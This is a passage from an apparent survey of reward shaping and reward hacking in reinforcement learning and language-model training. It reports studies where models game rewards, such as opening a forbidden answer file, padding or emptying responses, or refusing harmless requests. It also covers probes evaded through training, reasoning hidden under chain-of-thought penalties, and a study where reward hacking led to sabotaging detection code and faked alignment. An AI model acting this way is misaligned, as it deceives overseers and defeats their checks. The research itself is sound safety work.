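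Training also raised the hidden scores, though by less than the visible ones. So if the untrained model is the reference policy, the trained one did not hack its reward in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. Greater size did not lower the true reward either, whereas Pan and colleagues often found that it did. With the supervisor, two of three 7-billion-parameter runs reached a hidden score of about 10, while the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 25 before its training had finished.

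In another environment, the agent has to cross an island without stepping into the water. The visible reward and the hidden score are the same, but most of the trained models learned to walk into the water. Every step had a penalty of 1, so an agent that drowned early lost fewer points than one that wandered about.

Stating the goal in the prompt helped most. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score in the boat race from −9.1 to 22.0, still less than half the Thinking model's score without that instruction. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5-mini's score from 12.7 to 21.2, while a larger output limit did not help the Instruct model.

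Çağatan and Zhao found that changes to the training did little to stop the gaming. When they gave credit to individual steps instead of whole runs, the models ended up with the same strategies. A longer history of past moves made no difference. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut past the supervisor. A small bonus for randomness had no effect, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent.

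All the training runs also included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which did not prevent the gaming. Çağatan and Zhao did not vary the coefficient, and a stronger penalty would have kept the models close to a policy that could barely do the tasks. They did not test masks. A mask that blocked returning to the previous cell would have stopped the boat's two-cell loop, but not the shortcut past the supervisor.

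## Rewards and masks written by language models

Çağatan and Zhao's models did better once the prompt stated the goal. A designer can also describe the task to a language model and have it write the reward function, the action mask or both. The agent that learns from them may be a small neural network that never receives the description.

### From a sentence to reward code

The approach became known in 2023, when two groups used GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave the model a description of the task and the environment's source code with any existing reward removed. Their loop has four steps:

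1. The language model writes 16 reward functions.
2. A separate agent trains on each of them.
3. A fitness function, which comes with the benchmark, scores the trained agents.
4. The model receives the best reward function and a summary of how its parts and the fitness score changed during training. It then writes 16 new versions.

They ran five rounds per search and repeated the search five times, generating up to 400 reward functions per task. Without the summary, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

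Ma and colleagues report that the generated rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks. This figure seems to include ties, since it matches the 24 tasks on which they say the generated rewards did as well or better. They kept the benchmarks' learning algorithm settings, which favoured the experts because they were already tuned to the experts' rewards. But the search selected rewards using the same fitness function later used for the comparison, which favoured the generated rewards.

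One of their examples appears to contain a mistake. The reward is for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation, and it includes a penalty when the object spins faster than a threshold. But the penalty shrinks as the speed increases further, from 0.2 just above the threshold to about 0.001 one unit higher. The search can keep a reward with such a mistake as long as its fitness score is good.

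*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fitness function with feedback from a person. The language model writes the reward code and corrects it until it runs without errors. After training, a user watches a video of the agent and says what is wrong, and the model rewrites the code. Even without this feedback, the generated rewards did about as well as or better than expert-written ones on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. In a cube-stacking task, two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from zero to almost 100%.

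In a door-opening task, a generated reward beat the expert's partly because it left out the last stage, holding the door steady. Leaving out that stage made the task easier to learn but also changed the objective.

Both groups used a GPT-4 version from March 2023, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Reward machines

Some rewards depend on what the agent did earlier. An agent that delivers coffee should earn a reward for reaching the office only if it has already picked up the coffee. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, express such rewards with a finite-state machine. It has a set of states U, a starting state u₀, some terminal states, and two functions that give its next state and the reward:

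u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)) and r = δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)).

The labelling function L returns the events from a fixed list that have just occurred. In the coffee task, the machine starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ when the agent picks up the coffee. Reaching the office while the machine is in u₁ gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Stepping on one of the office's decorations also ends the episode, but with no reward.

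The reward depends on the agent's history, but an agent that observes both s and u faces an ordinary MDP. Because the machine has finitely many states, it can't keep an unlimited count, such as how often the agent has visited a room.

A program can also use the machine to compute a potential. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) does this by treating each transition of the machine as a single step. With a discount of 0.9 per transition, the potential is 0.81 before the agent has the coffee and 0.9 afterwards. If γ is 0.99, the agent gets a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.081 for picking up the coffee.

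In *ARM-FM* (2025), pretrained models write reward machines from a description of the task. Somebody still has to provide the labelling function or a way to generate it.

### A tree of rewards and masks

Potteiger and colleagues use GPT-5 to write masks as well as rewards. They organise both in a behaviour tree, a structure that roboticists use to coordinate a robot's actions. At every step, a program goes through the tree from the top, and each leaf reports success, failure or that it is still running. The tree has one branch for each subtask, with three leaves:

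- The completion leaf succeeds if the subtask is done.
- The proximity leaf keeps running until the agent is near the relevant object. Its mask allows only actions for moving.
- The handling leaf runs until the subtask is done. Its mask allows the actions for handling the object and may forbid moving.

If the completion leaf succeeds, the program goes on to the next subtask. Otherwise it checks the proximity leaf and, if the agent is near enough, the handling leaf. The last leaf it reaches determines the mask.

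The agent gets a reward when a completion or proximity condition becomes true and a penalty when the condition becomes false again. If the agent drops a key, for example, it gets the penalty, and the program returns to the subtask and masks for picking up the key.

The penalty for dropping the key also keeps the agent from collecting reward in a loop, as the bicycle agent did, as long as the penalty is at least as large as the reward for picking up the key. Rewarding only the first pickup would also prevent such loops, but the agent would then get no immediate reward for recovering a dropped key.

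The main example is a grid with several rooms. The agent has to fetch a key from one of six rooms, unlock another door and reach the goal behind it. The colours in the instruction vary, which gives 36 versions of the task. GPT-5 divided the task into four subtasks: open the door to the key's room, pick up the key, open the locked door, and reach the goal.

For the first subtask, the agent counts as near if it is at most one cell from the door. Until then it can only turn left, turn right or move forward. Once it is near, it can turn or operate the door. The masks for this subtask never allow it to pick up or drop anything.

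### Checking the conditions with a solver

GPT-5 first wrote a condition that counted the subtask as complete if the door was open. But the environment doesn't report a door as open while the agent stands in the doorway. The condition would have become false as the agent walked through, and the agent would have received a penalty as if it had closed the door.

Potteiger and colleagues caught this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. They gave it a formal model of the environment and a formula for the completed task. It then checked three main requirements:

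- Every run that ends with the task complete must have completed each subtask at some point.
- The agent must be near the relevant object just before it completes a subtask.
- There must be runs that complete the task without undoing any subtask.

The solver also has to find runs in which each condition is never true, because a condition that always holds would pass the first check without meaning anything.

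When a check fails, the language model receives the faulty condition and a description of the failure, along with a counterexample if the failure involves either of the first two requirements. The door condition failed the third requirement, and GPT-5 corrected it by also accepting the case where the agent hides the door. In a task with a gripper and two possible targets, the counterexample was a run in which the block reached its target before the gripper counted as near. GPT-5 fixed this by increasing the distance that counts as near.

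These checks finish before training starts, unlike a shield, which restricts the agent while it acts. They cover runs of only 25 steps, although an episode in the locked-room task can last 190. The condition also passes if the solver times out before finding a counterexample, though this never happened in the experiments. For the gripper tasks, the formal model is only an abstraction of the simulator.

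The requirements also cover only the completion and proximity conditions, so the designer might not discover until training that a mask makes the task impossible.

### What the penalties and masks contribute

Potteiger and colleagues tested the trees on five families of tasks, three in grids and two with the gripper. They compared the full tree with the same tree without masks, a version without masks that rewarded each subtask only once, and a reward for the finished task alone. They trained each version four times. In half of the experiments, the agent had a 5% chance at each step of dropping what it held.

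Agents given only the final reward almost never succeeded. In the locked-room task, the hardest of the five, agents with the full tree succeeded at least 80% of the time on average. The tree without masks, like every other version without them, stayed at or below 70%, so the masks seem to account for much of the gain. In the two-target gripper task, the version that rewarded each subtask once almost never succeeded, while both trees succeeded more than 60% of the time. The penalties and repeated rewards mattered more in this task, and the agents without masks sometimes did slightly better than those with them. Potteiger and colleagues suggest that the masks can rule out better solutions.

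They also transferred agents from one of the grid tasks to a realistic drone simulator. The drone flew the route there, but the grid program still handled the keys and doors. These are the success rates over 100 episodes:

| Training reward | No random drops | Random drops |
|---|---|---|
| Finished task only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Each subtask once | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Tree without masks | 0.94 | 0.45 |
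| Tree with masks | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The second row is odd because random drops should make the task harder. Trained agents probably differ a lot from one another, so the gap between 0.45 and 0.94 may be partly luck.

All the versions with subtask rewards used conditions that GPT-5 had written. The experiments therefore test the penalties and masks, and don't show whether GPT-5 writes better rewards than a person.

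### When a generated reward can be trusted

Booth and colleagues found that a reward that works for one learning algorithm may fail for another. A reward that suits an experienced agent can also be a poor one to start with. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies how a reward's usefulness changes as a single agent improves. It copies a partly trained agent once for each candidate reward, trains each copy briefly on its own reward, and compares the copies on a common measure of success.

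They tried this with three hand-designed rewards for a simulated robot arm that has to open a cabinet. A comparison counted as reliable if the same reward won at least three quarters of the repeated trials by a clear margin. The table gives the winner (A or B) of each reliable comparison:

| Length of trial (updates) | Checkpoint 500 | Checkpoint 1,000 | Checkpoint 1,500 | Checkpoint 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
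| 50 | – | – | A | – |
| 100 | – | – | A | – |
| 200 | – | B | – | – |
| 400 | – | B | B | – |

Wu and colleagues conclude that comparisons become informative once the agent is competent enough. Their results support the warning about weak agents, but not a simple competence threshold, because no comparison was reliable at the last checkpoint, and at checkpoint 1,500 short and long trials reliably favoured different rewards.

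They then trained agents on a dense reward for 50 epochs before switching to one closer to the real task. Over eight runs, these agents' peak success averaged 0.389, compared with 0.215 for agents that used only the second reward. At the end of training, average success was 0.163 and 0.022, respectively. The difference in peaks could easily be due to chance (p = 0.305). When the agents that used only the second reward were given as much extra training as the comparisons had used, their peak rose to 0.339, but their final success stayed at about 0.02.

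The same switch raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639 for one set of candidate rewards written by a language model, and from 0.145 to 0.207 for another. With ten candidates instead of three, the comparisons identified the best reward only half the time. Wu and colleagues recommend the method for small sets of candidates, and mainly as a diagnostic.

They call generated rewards "hypotheses" about which reward will train the agent well. The term recalls inverse reward design, which instead tries to infer what the designer wants.

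### Where the difficulty goes

All these automatic checks need a standard of success from outside the generated reward. Ma and colleagues use a fitness function, and Wu and colleagues use a success rate. Potteiger and colleagues need a formula for the completed task, a list of facts the formulas can refer to, and a model of how the environment works. With such a standard, a language model can save the designer a lot of work on shaping, but it can't determine whether the standard is right.

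Suppose the household robot's owner defines a tidy kitchen as one with nothing on the counters. Even if a solver confirms that a generated reward matches this definition, the robot may still throw away the letter under the newspaper, because doing so helps clear the counters.

Reward machines have a similar weakness in the labelling function. Parac and colleagues use a vision-language model to label images, so nobody has to program the labels. But if the model wrongly labels 2% of images as showing a delivered coffee, and the errors are independent, a run of 100 images has an 87% chance of at least one false delivery. Parac and colleagues therefore keep a probability for each state of the machine instead of committing to one. The generated machine also includes preconditions, such as a drawer having to be unlocked before it can be open. They report higher success rates than with other vision-based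 rewards in all three test domains, but they still need some correctly labelled runs to estimate how often the vision model is wrong.

A defender of the approach could reply that instructions in ordinary language imply exceptions that code leaves out. Most people told to "tidy the kitchen" know not to throw away the post, and a language model may apply the same exception.

Ma and colleagues had a person describe in words how a simulated humanoid should run, without using a fitness function. Twenty people then compared videos, and a large majority preferred this humanoid to the one trained with Eureka's best automatic reward. The preferred humanoid ran a little slower, but its gait was safer and more stable, qualities the fitness function had not captured.

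But in that experiment, a person watched the humanoid and said what to change. Xie and colleagues also needed human feedback when they told a four-legged robot to lie down and it ended up upside down. One sentence of feedback fixed the problem, but GPT-4 had not supplied the missing condition itself. These cases suggest that words are a convenient way to add an exception once somebody has noticed it. They are weaker evidence that a model will add exceptions nobody has mentioned. The preconditions in Parac and colleagues' machines are better evidence of that, since the task descriptions didn't always require them, but the language model had received a written account of the environment's physical constraints.

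The model also has to express the exception in code. Text2Reward relies on access to the task's source code, as *DrS* (2024) points out, and Eureka needs the environment's variables. If the household robot's software records only "paper on counter", a language model may be unable to write a reward that distinguishes a letter from a newspaper, even if it has learned that letters matter.

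## Shaping terms in the training of language models

Eureka and Text2Reward used a language model to write rewards for another agent, but reinforcement learning can also train the language model itself. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next token, a word or part of one. Each action adds its token to the text, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length.

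The base reward usually arrives only when the model has finished its response, so it is sparse. It may be a score from a reward model trained on human preferences, a grade from another language model, or the result of an automatic check, such as whether the answer matches a known solution or the code passes its unit tests. All of these are proxies. For example, a program that merely prints the expected outputs will pass the unit tests.

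### Length, format and language

Language-model training nearly always uses a discount factor of 1, so a correct answer earns the same reward at any length, as every escape did for the robot in the maze. Many designers add a length penalty, and Yang and colleagues describe several versions. DAPO penalises responses above a threshold length, and the penalty grows with the excess. LCPO states a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it. LEASH raises the weight of its penalty during training while responses exceed the target length and lowers it when they are shorter. A discount factor slightly below 1 would also favour short answers, though Yang and colleagues note that hardly anyone has tried this. With γ = 0.9999, a reward of 1 is worth 0.90 at the start of a 1,000-token response and 0.37 at the start of a 10,000-token one.

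Reward shaping is sometimes described as a way to guide learning without substantially altering the optimal policy, but that description doesn't fit length penalties. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a model answers correctly 60% of the time with 2,000 tokens and 70% of the time with 8,000. A penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens reduces the average rewards to 0.56 and 0.54, so the shorter, less accurate answers become the better choice. This switch happens at a penalty of about 0.017 per thousand tokens. If the designer turned the penalty into a potential, the model would get all of it back at the end and have no reason to be brief.

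DeepSeek used two other common terms to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (2025). One rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and its answer between fixed markers, so that a program could find and check the answer. The other rewarded it for reasoning in a single language, measured by the share of words in that language. DeepSeek found that the language term slightly lowered performance but kept it because it also wanted people to be able to read the reasoning easily.

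Yang and colleagues warn that every added term gives the policy something else to exploit. A reward for careful reasoning, for instance, can teach a model to insert transition words and logical markers without reasoning more carefully.

### Paying for each step

A long solution may contain one mistake in twenty steps, and a reward for the final answer doesn't show which step is wrong. A process reward model scores each step separately, so the designer has to decide how to combine the scores.

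Suppose a model earns 0.8 for each sound step in a solution, and these rewards are summed. Five steps earn 4 and ten earn 8, so the model can double its reward by splitting every step in two. If each step instead earns the change in the estimated chance of success, and that chance rises from 0.5 to 0.9 over the solution, the total is 0.4 however many steps there are. The intermediate estimates cancel, as in potential-based shaping. Unlike a proper potential, however, the estimate doesn't return to zero at the end. The model therefore keeps the 0.4 even if the solution is wrong, so it still gains from wrong solutions that get high estimates.

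*Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes step rewards of this kind. It defines a step's progress as the change in the likelihood of a correct final response from before the step to after it. This likelihood is the chance that a separate policy, called the prover, reaches the correct response when it completes the solution from that point. A prover that can recover from any mistake, or one that never reaches the answer, would give every step a progress score close to zero, because its chance of success is about the same after a good step as after a bad one.

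Searching among candidate solutions with models trained to predict this progress was more than 8% more accurate, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient, as searching with models that score only the final result. Search is a less demanding test of a reward than training, because the policy that writes the candidates doesn't learn from the scores. *Rewarding Progress* also reports better exploration during reinforcement learning.

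Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, kept the ordinary step scores but replaced their sum with their minimum. People who use process reward models to choose among finished solutions commonly rank each solution by its worst step, so Cheng and colleagues made training follow the same rule. If r₁ to rₙ are the step scores and w is the worst step, the return from step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

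For example, suppose four steps have scores of 0.8, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.6. Under summation, the returns from each step onwards are 1.7, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6, so even the faulty third step has a positive return. Under the minimum, they are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0. Padding the response with extra steps no longer raises the return either, since ten steps of 0.8 have the same minimum as five.

In practice, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight,

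rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T),

and then add up the results as usual. With T = 0.1, as in their experiments, nearly all the weight in the example falls on the third step.

They trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With summation, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score had dropped to about 30, below the 39.5 of the untrained model. Steps in which the model planned its approach had scored higher than steps that attempted the solution, so it learned to plan and never solve anything. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. These are the average scores on five mathematics tests:

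| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Answer checks only | Step scores, with answer checks on 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Step scores worked about as well as answer checks and reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps. The evidence for combining them is weaker than the table suggests, because almost all of the gain from 49.3 to 53.3 comes from one test, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. The average on the other four tests rose only from 45.4 to 46.0. The scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run.

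Using the minimum step score delayed gaming but didn't prevent it. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on step scores alone, the number of correct answers fell sharply at training step 270 while the process reward rose. The model had learned to write "Thank you." or nothing. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these openings a high score even though no solution followed. The minimum may also have contributed, because an extra step can lower it but never raise it, so a very short response is safest.

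Automatic answer checks did not fully solve the problem. In one run that combined them with doubled process rewards, the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that still ended with the correct answer, so the checker accepted them. Training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried giving such responses no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways that their detector missed.

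### Limiting how much a high score can pay

Other designers keep the single score for the whole response but change its scale. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that the reward should have an upper limit, rise quickly at first and then level off. They compare the score of a response, r, with the score of a response from the reference policy to the same prompt, r_ref, and use

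r′ = σ(r − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The shaped reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new response to the reference one. A response that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5, one that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, and one that scores 10 points higher gets almost exactly 1. A model that always beats the reference by 2 points therefore gets a higher average reward than one that beats it by 10 points half the time and falls 2 points short the other half, even though its average lead in raw score is 2 points instead of 4.

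Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with a reward model that picked the response labelled as better in about 70% of test pairs. The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained model's responses to those of the starting model, with an adjustment for length, and the scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation:

| Reward | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
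| Starting model, no further training | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped score | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| Score from an average of five reward models | 60.7 | 4.73 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid, σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8 | 5.06 |

Clipping also limits the reward, but it failed completely. Its limits probably rose with the running mean as the model found higher-scoring responses, so they never stopped the model for long. Fixed ceilings did reduce gaming in the same set-up.

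The sigmoid's lead over the unshaped score depends heavily on when the two are compared. The unshaped run had collapsed by the end of this training, and stopping it earlier would have given a much better model. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer, so the designer doesn't have to stop at exactly the right moment. On one of the four models they tested, Qwen3-4B-Base, the unshaped score caused no collapse and the benefit was less evident. Their judges were mostly language models, but two of the researchers also rated 200 comparisons, and each agreed with the automatic judge on about 75% of them.

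The sigmoid probably works more by slowing the shift toward flawed answers than by changing where training would eventually lead. With a KL weight of β = 1, the rare flawed answer that had a reward of 10 when all others had 1 made up 89% of the trained model's outputs. The sigmoid would reduce its share to about 0.2%. But Fu and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.005, at which the optimal policy gives the flawed answer almost every time even with the sigmoid. The sigmoid removes most of the extra reward for moving from a good score to an extreme one, which leaves the designer more time to stop training.

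### Exaggerating the reward on purpose

A KL penalty keeps a model close to its reference policy even when that policy favors worse responses. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these at 1 and 2, respectively. Using those values as rewards, with β = 1, raises the share of neutral responses only to 23%, and the user's average value is 1.23. Using rewards of 0 and 3 instead raises the neutral share to 69% and the average value to 1.69.

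Wang and colleagues treat this as a game in which the designer chooses a reward first and the model then optimises it under the KL penalty. The reward has to stay between 0 and a bound, B, which also limits how far the model can move from the reference policy. They prove that, if u(y) is the user's value for response y, the best reward for the designer to choose is

r(y) = B if u(y) > m, and 0 if u(y) < m,

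where the threshold m equals the user's average value under the policy that results. In the example, B is 3 and m is 1.69, which lies between the values of the two responses as it should.

The reason is fairly simple. Raising the reward for one response makes it more likely at the expense of the others. If U is the user's current average value, the effect on U is

∂U/∂r(y) = π(y) · [u(y) − U] / β.

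This is positive for every response better than average and negative for every response worse than average, so the designer should push each reward as far as the bound allows.

With only two responses, the designer could get the same result by keeping the true values and lowering β to 1/3. The methods differ when there are more responses. A lower β favours the highest-scoring response most, while the threshold gives the same reward to every response above it. This offers some protection if the highest scores are mistakes, but it removes any reason to prefer an excellent response to an adequate one. Wang and colleagues therefore use a smoother version in their experiments, B · σ(α(u − m)), where α sets how sharp the threshold is. Fu and colleagues use a similar sigmoid, but centre it on the score of a reference response instead of m.

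They tested it by adjusting a model's token choices during generation, without training the model. For each prompt, they estimated m from ten sampled responses. In all six comparisons, their reward produced responses with a higher average u than the unshaped reward. With Qwen3-8B on one set of prompts, for example, the average was 2.95 without adjustment, 3.26 with the unshaped reward and 3.40 with theirs. Using the plain average of the ten samples as the threshold gave 3.30.

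GPT-4 rated responses from Wang and colleagues' method as good as or better than those from the unshaped reward in about 67% of comparisons. This figure counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would score above 50%. Wang and colleagues also assume that u is what the user wants, but in practice u comes from a reward model. If that model scores a bad response above the threshold, the method will promote it as strongly as the best response. A policy in training would have many opportunities to find such responses, and Wang and colleagues leave training to future work.

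### Penalties aimed at gaming

A designer who knows what gaming looks like can penalise it directly. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model that has already learned to game its reward. It reconstructs a reward function by comparing the model's responses with those it gave before the training. It then breaks that function into interpretable features, such as response length, and flags a feature as suspect if its average contribution to the reward in known examples of gaming is positive and more than two standard deviations above normal.

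One of the remedies is to retrain the model on

R_clean − η · R_hack,

where R_clean is the part of the reward that comes from ordinary features, R_hack is the part from suspect ones, and η is a weight. Suppose a padded response gets 3 points from ordinary features and 2 from its length, while a concise one gets 2.8 and 0.5. The padded response wins under the original reward, by 5 to 3.3. With η = 1, the concise one wins by 2.3 to 1.

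Beigi and colleagues report that the reconstructed reward correlated at 0.89 or higher with the true one, and that the suspect features identified gamed responses with over 90% precision. Their remedies reduced gaming and kept the model's other abilities within 3% of their original level. They tested three known kinds of gaming, including excessive length and needless refusals. The method needs examples of gaming, so it can't find a kind that nobody has noticed. It may also penalise a feature that is sometimes useful, since some questions need long answers.

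### Penalties from internal representations

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to penalise gaming. They detect a concept in these activations with a simple program called a probe. Here the concept is a forbidden action, which the probe represents as a direction, v, in activation space.

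In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B was trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model was given a range that contained the target, and the exact target was in a file it had been told not to open. A correct solution earned a reward of 1 on the first attempt, 0.9 on the second and less on later ones, whether or not the model had opened the file.

For each attempt i at a puzzle, the probe's score, Mᵢ, was the highest value of v · z over all tokens, where z is the activation in one layer. Fel and colleagues compared this with the other attempts in the same group of 32 and subtracted the result from the reward:

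rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λ_g · (Mᵢ − mean of M) / (standard deviation of M).

The weight λ_g is at most 0.4 and shrinks when the rewards within a group become more alike.

With ordinary training, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and the share in which it solved the puzzle without the file fell to zero. With the penalty, the model almost stopped opening the file within about ten updates, and by the end it solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without it. A penalty based on a random direction did not have this effect.

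Fel and colleagues also tried discarding every training attempt in which the model opened the file. This worked in one of three runs. Discarded attempts, like masked actions, give the model no gradient against opening the file, which may explain the failures.

The experiment shows that the penalty stopped one action, but not that it taught the model to solve puzzles as intended. The model could learn from experience that the target was always the lowest number in the range. Its high rate of "honest" solutions may therefore come partly from this second shortcut, which the designers permitted. The formula also suggests that the penalty has to take effect early. If every attempt in a group opens the file and succeeds at once, all the rewards are equal, λ_g is zero and the penalty disappears.

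Training against a probe can make the probe useless for monitoring. Fel and colleagues compared two penalties. One affected only which responses the model learned to give, while the other also passed gradients through the probe, so it could change the activations directly. Both stopped the model from opening the file. But with gradients through the probe, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% after 150 updates, where guessing would give 50%. It stayed between 87% and 90% in the other versions. A newly fitted probe reached at least 97% in every case, so the activations still contained the information, but in a form the original probe could no longer detect.

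A penalty on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out, can teach the model to hide the penalised behaviour instead of giving it up. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it does not show the chain of thought to its automated graders.

Discarding samples also did little to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Fel and colleagues studied a stage of preference training that made a model more sycophantic, although a language model judged fewer than 1% of the training responses to be sycophantic. Removing 30,000 of the most suspect pairs reduced the problem only slightly. A penalty on how much the model's preference between two responses depended on the sycophancy direction worked better. It kept sycophancy near its earlier level while preserving the other benefits of the training. The model seems to have learned the tendency from small differences across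 the whole data set, so there may have been no bad samples to remove.

In another experiment, the internal score was the model's entire reward, apart from a KL term that kept the model near its starting point. The model earned more when a probe found less harmful content in its answers. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, a measure of harmfulness on dangerous requests fell from 0.70 to 0.01. But the share of harmless requests that the model answered also fell, from 98% to 80%, the lowest level Fel and colleagues allowed when selecting the checkpoint. On a separate set of harmless requests, it fell from 91% to 67%. After longer training, the model produced moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the probe scored as harmless. Language models game ordinary reward models in the same way. These results come from one training run per setting.

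### What a model learns from gaming

A loophole in one training environment can affect behaviour in others. Fel and colleagues gave the models trained on Countdown a set of chess puzzles, with the best move in a forbidden file. None of the models had trained on chess:

| Training on Countdown | Opened the forbidden file | Solved the puzzle without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reward | 99% | 1% |
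| Penalty from the model's own activations | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty from a separate, frozen model | at most 0.4% | 71% |

The two tasks were deliberately similar, so the transfer is not very surprising. Anthropic found a much broader effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompt or in additional training documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming environments they knew to be exploitable, taken from Anthropic's own training. One way to cheat was to end the program with a success signal before any test could fail.

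The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to behave badly in ways the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still behaved badly when it worked as an agent.

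The researchers made cheating easier to learn by describing the tricks and choosing vulnerable environments, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in normal training. But it does make loopholes a more serious problem. The loophole in CoastRunners only lost a boat race, while a language model that learns to cheat on unit tests may also cheat in work that has no unit tests.

Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider effects. Permitting it had a similar result. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still learned to cheat but mostly did not become malicious elsewhere. The reward was the same with or without this permission. The wider effects seem to have depended on whether the model learned to cheat as a violation of its instructions or as a way of following them. This technique, called inoculation prompting, does not work for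 every problem. When Fel and colleagues tried it against sycophancy, it did no better than training the model less.

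## Restricting what language models and agents can do

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and restrict what the model can write, usually through constrained decoding, which is an action mask on tokens. Programs that read a model's output often need an exact format, such as JSON (a standard text format for data), and one missing bracket can make the output unreadable.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes how to restrict a language model's output to valid texts. The designer writes a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. Before each new token, a parser takes the text so far and returns every token that could still lead to a valid text. The program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities and picks a token. This needs no training, but the program must have access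 to the model's token probabilities.

### How the mask distorts the output

The parser checks only that a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to write one. Suppose the model starts a text with token A 90% of the time and with token B 10% of the time. Without a mask, only 1% of the texts starting with A would end validly, but all of those starting with B would. The mask permits both tokens, so 90% of the masked outputs start with A. If the program let the model write 1,000 texts without the mask and discarded the invalid ones, it would keep 9 that start with A and 100 that start with B, so only about 8% of the outputs would start with A.

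Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, formalised this problem. Let p(x) be the model's probability for the next token x, and c(x) the chance that the model ends with a valid text if it writes freely after x. The two methods choose x with probabilities proportional to

masking: p(x) if c(x) > 0, otherwise 0;
discarding invalid texts: p(x) · c(x).

In reinforcement learning terms, c is the value function for a reward of 1 on a valid ending. Masking treats every c above zero as if it were 1.

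Discarding the original model's invalid texts gives the policy with the smallest KL divergence from that model among all policies that write only valid texts. In the example, its divergence is 2.2 nats, compared with at least 4.1 nats for the masked policy.

Park and colleagues asked the model Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1, the share fell to 30%. The model still started with 0 about half the time, and the mask then forced it to write four more zeros.

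Discarding invalid texts is too slow when nearly all of them are invalid. Park and colleagues proposed an algorithm that starts as ordinary masking and lowers its estimates of c as it samples, using the probability that the mask removed. It converges to the right distribution, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that it can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. The algorithm's effect on correctness was mixed. On one programming problem, 1,588 of 2,000 samples were correct, compared with 12 under masking, but on another, 69 were correct, compared with 363 under masking.

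Learning c in advance takes less computation. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict c from the parser's internal state and the candidate token, using 1,000 freely written texts per grammar. The KL divergence from the right distribution was on average four to five times lower than with masking, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long.

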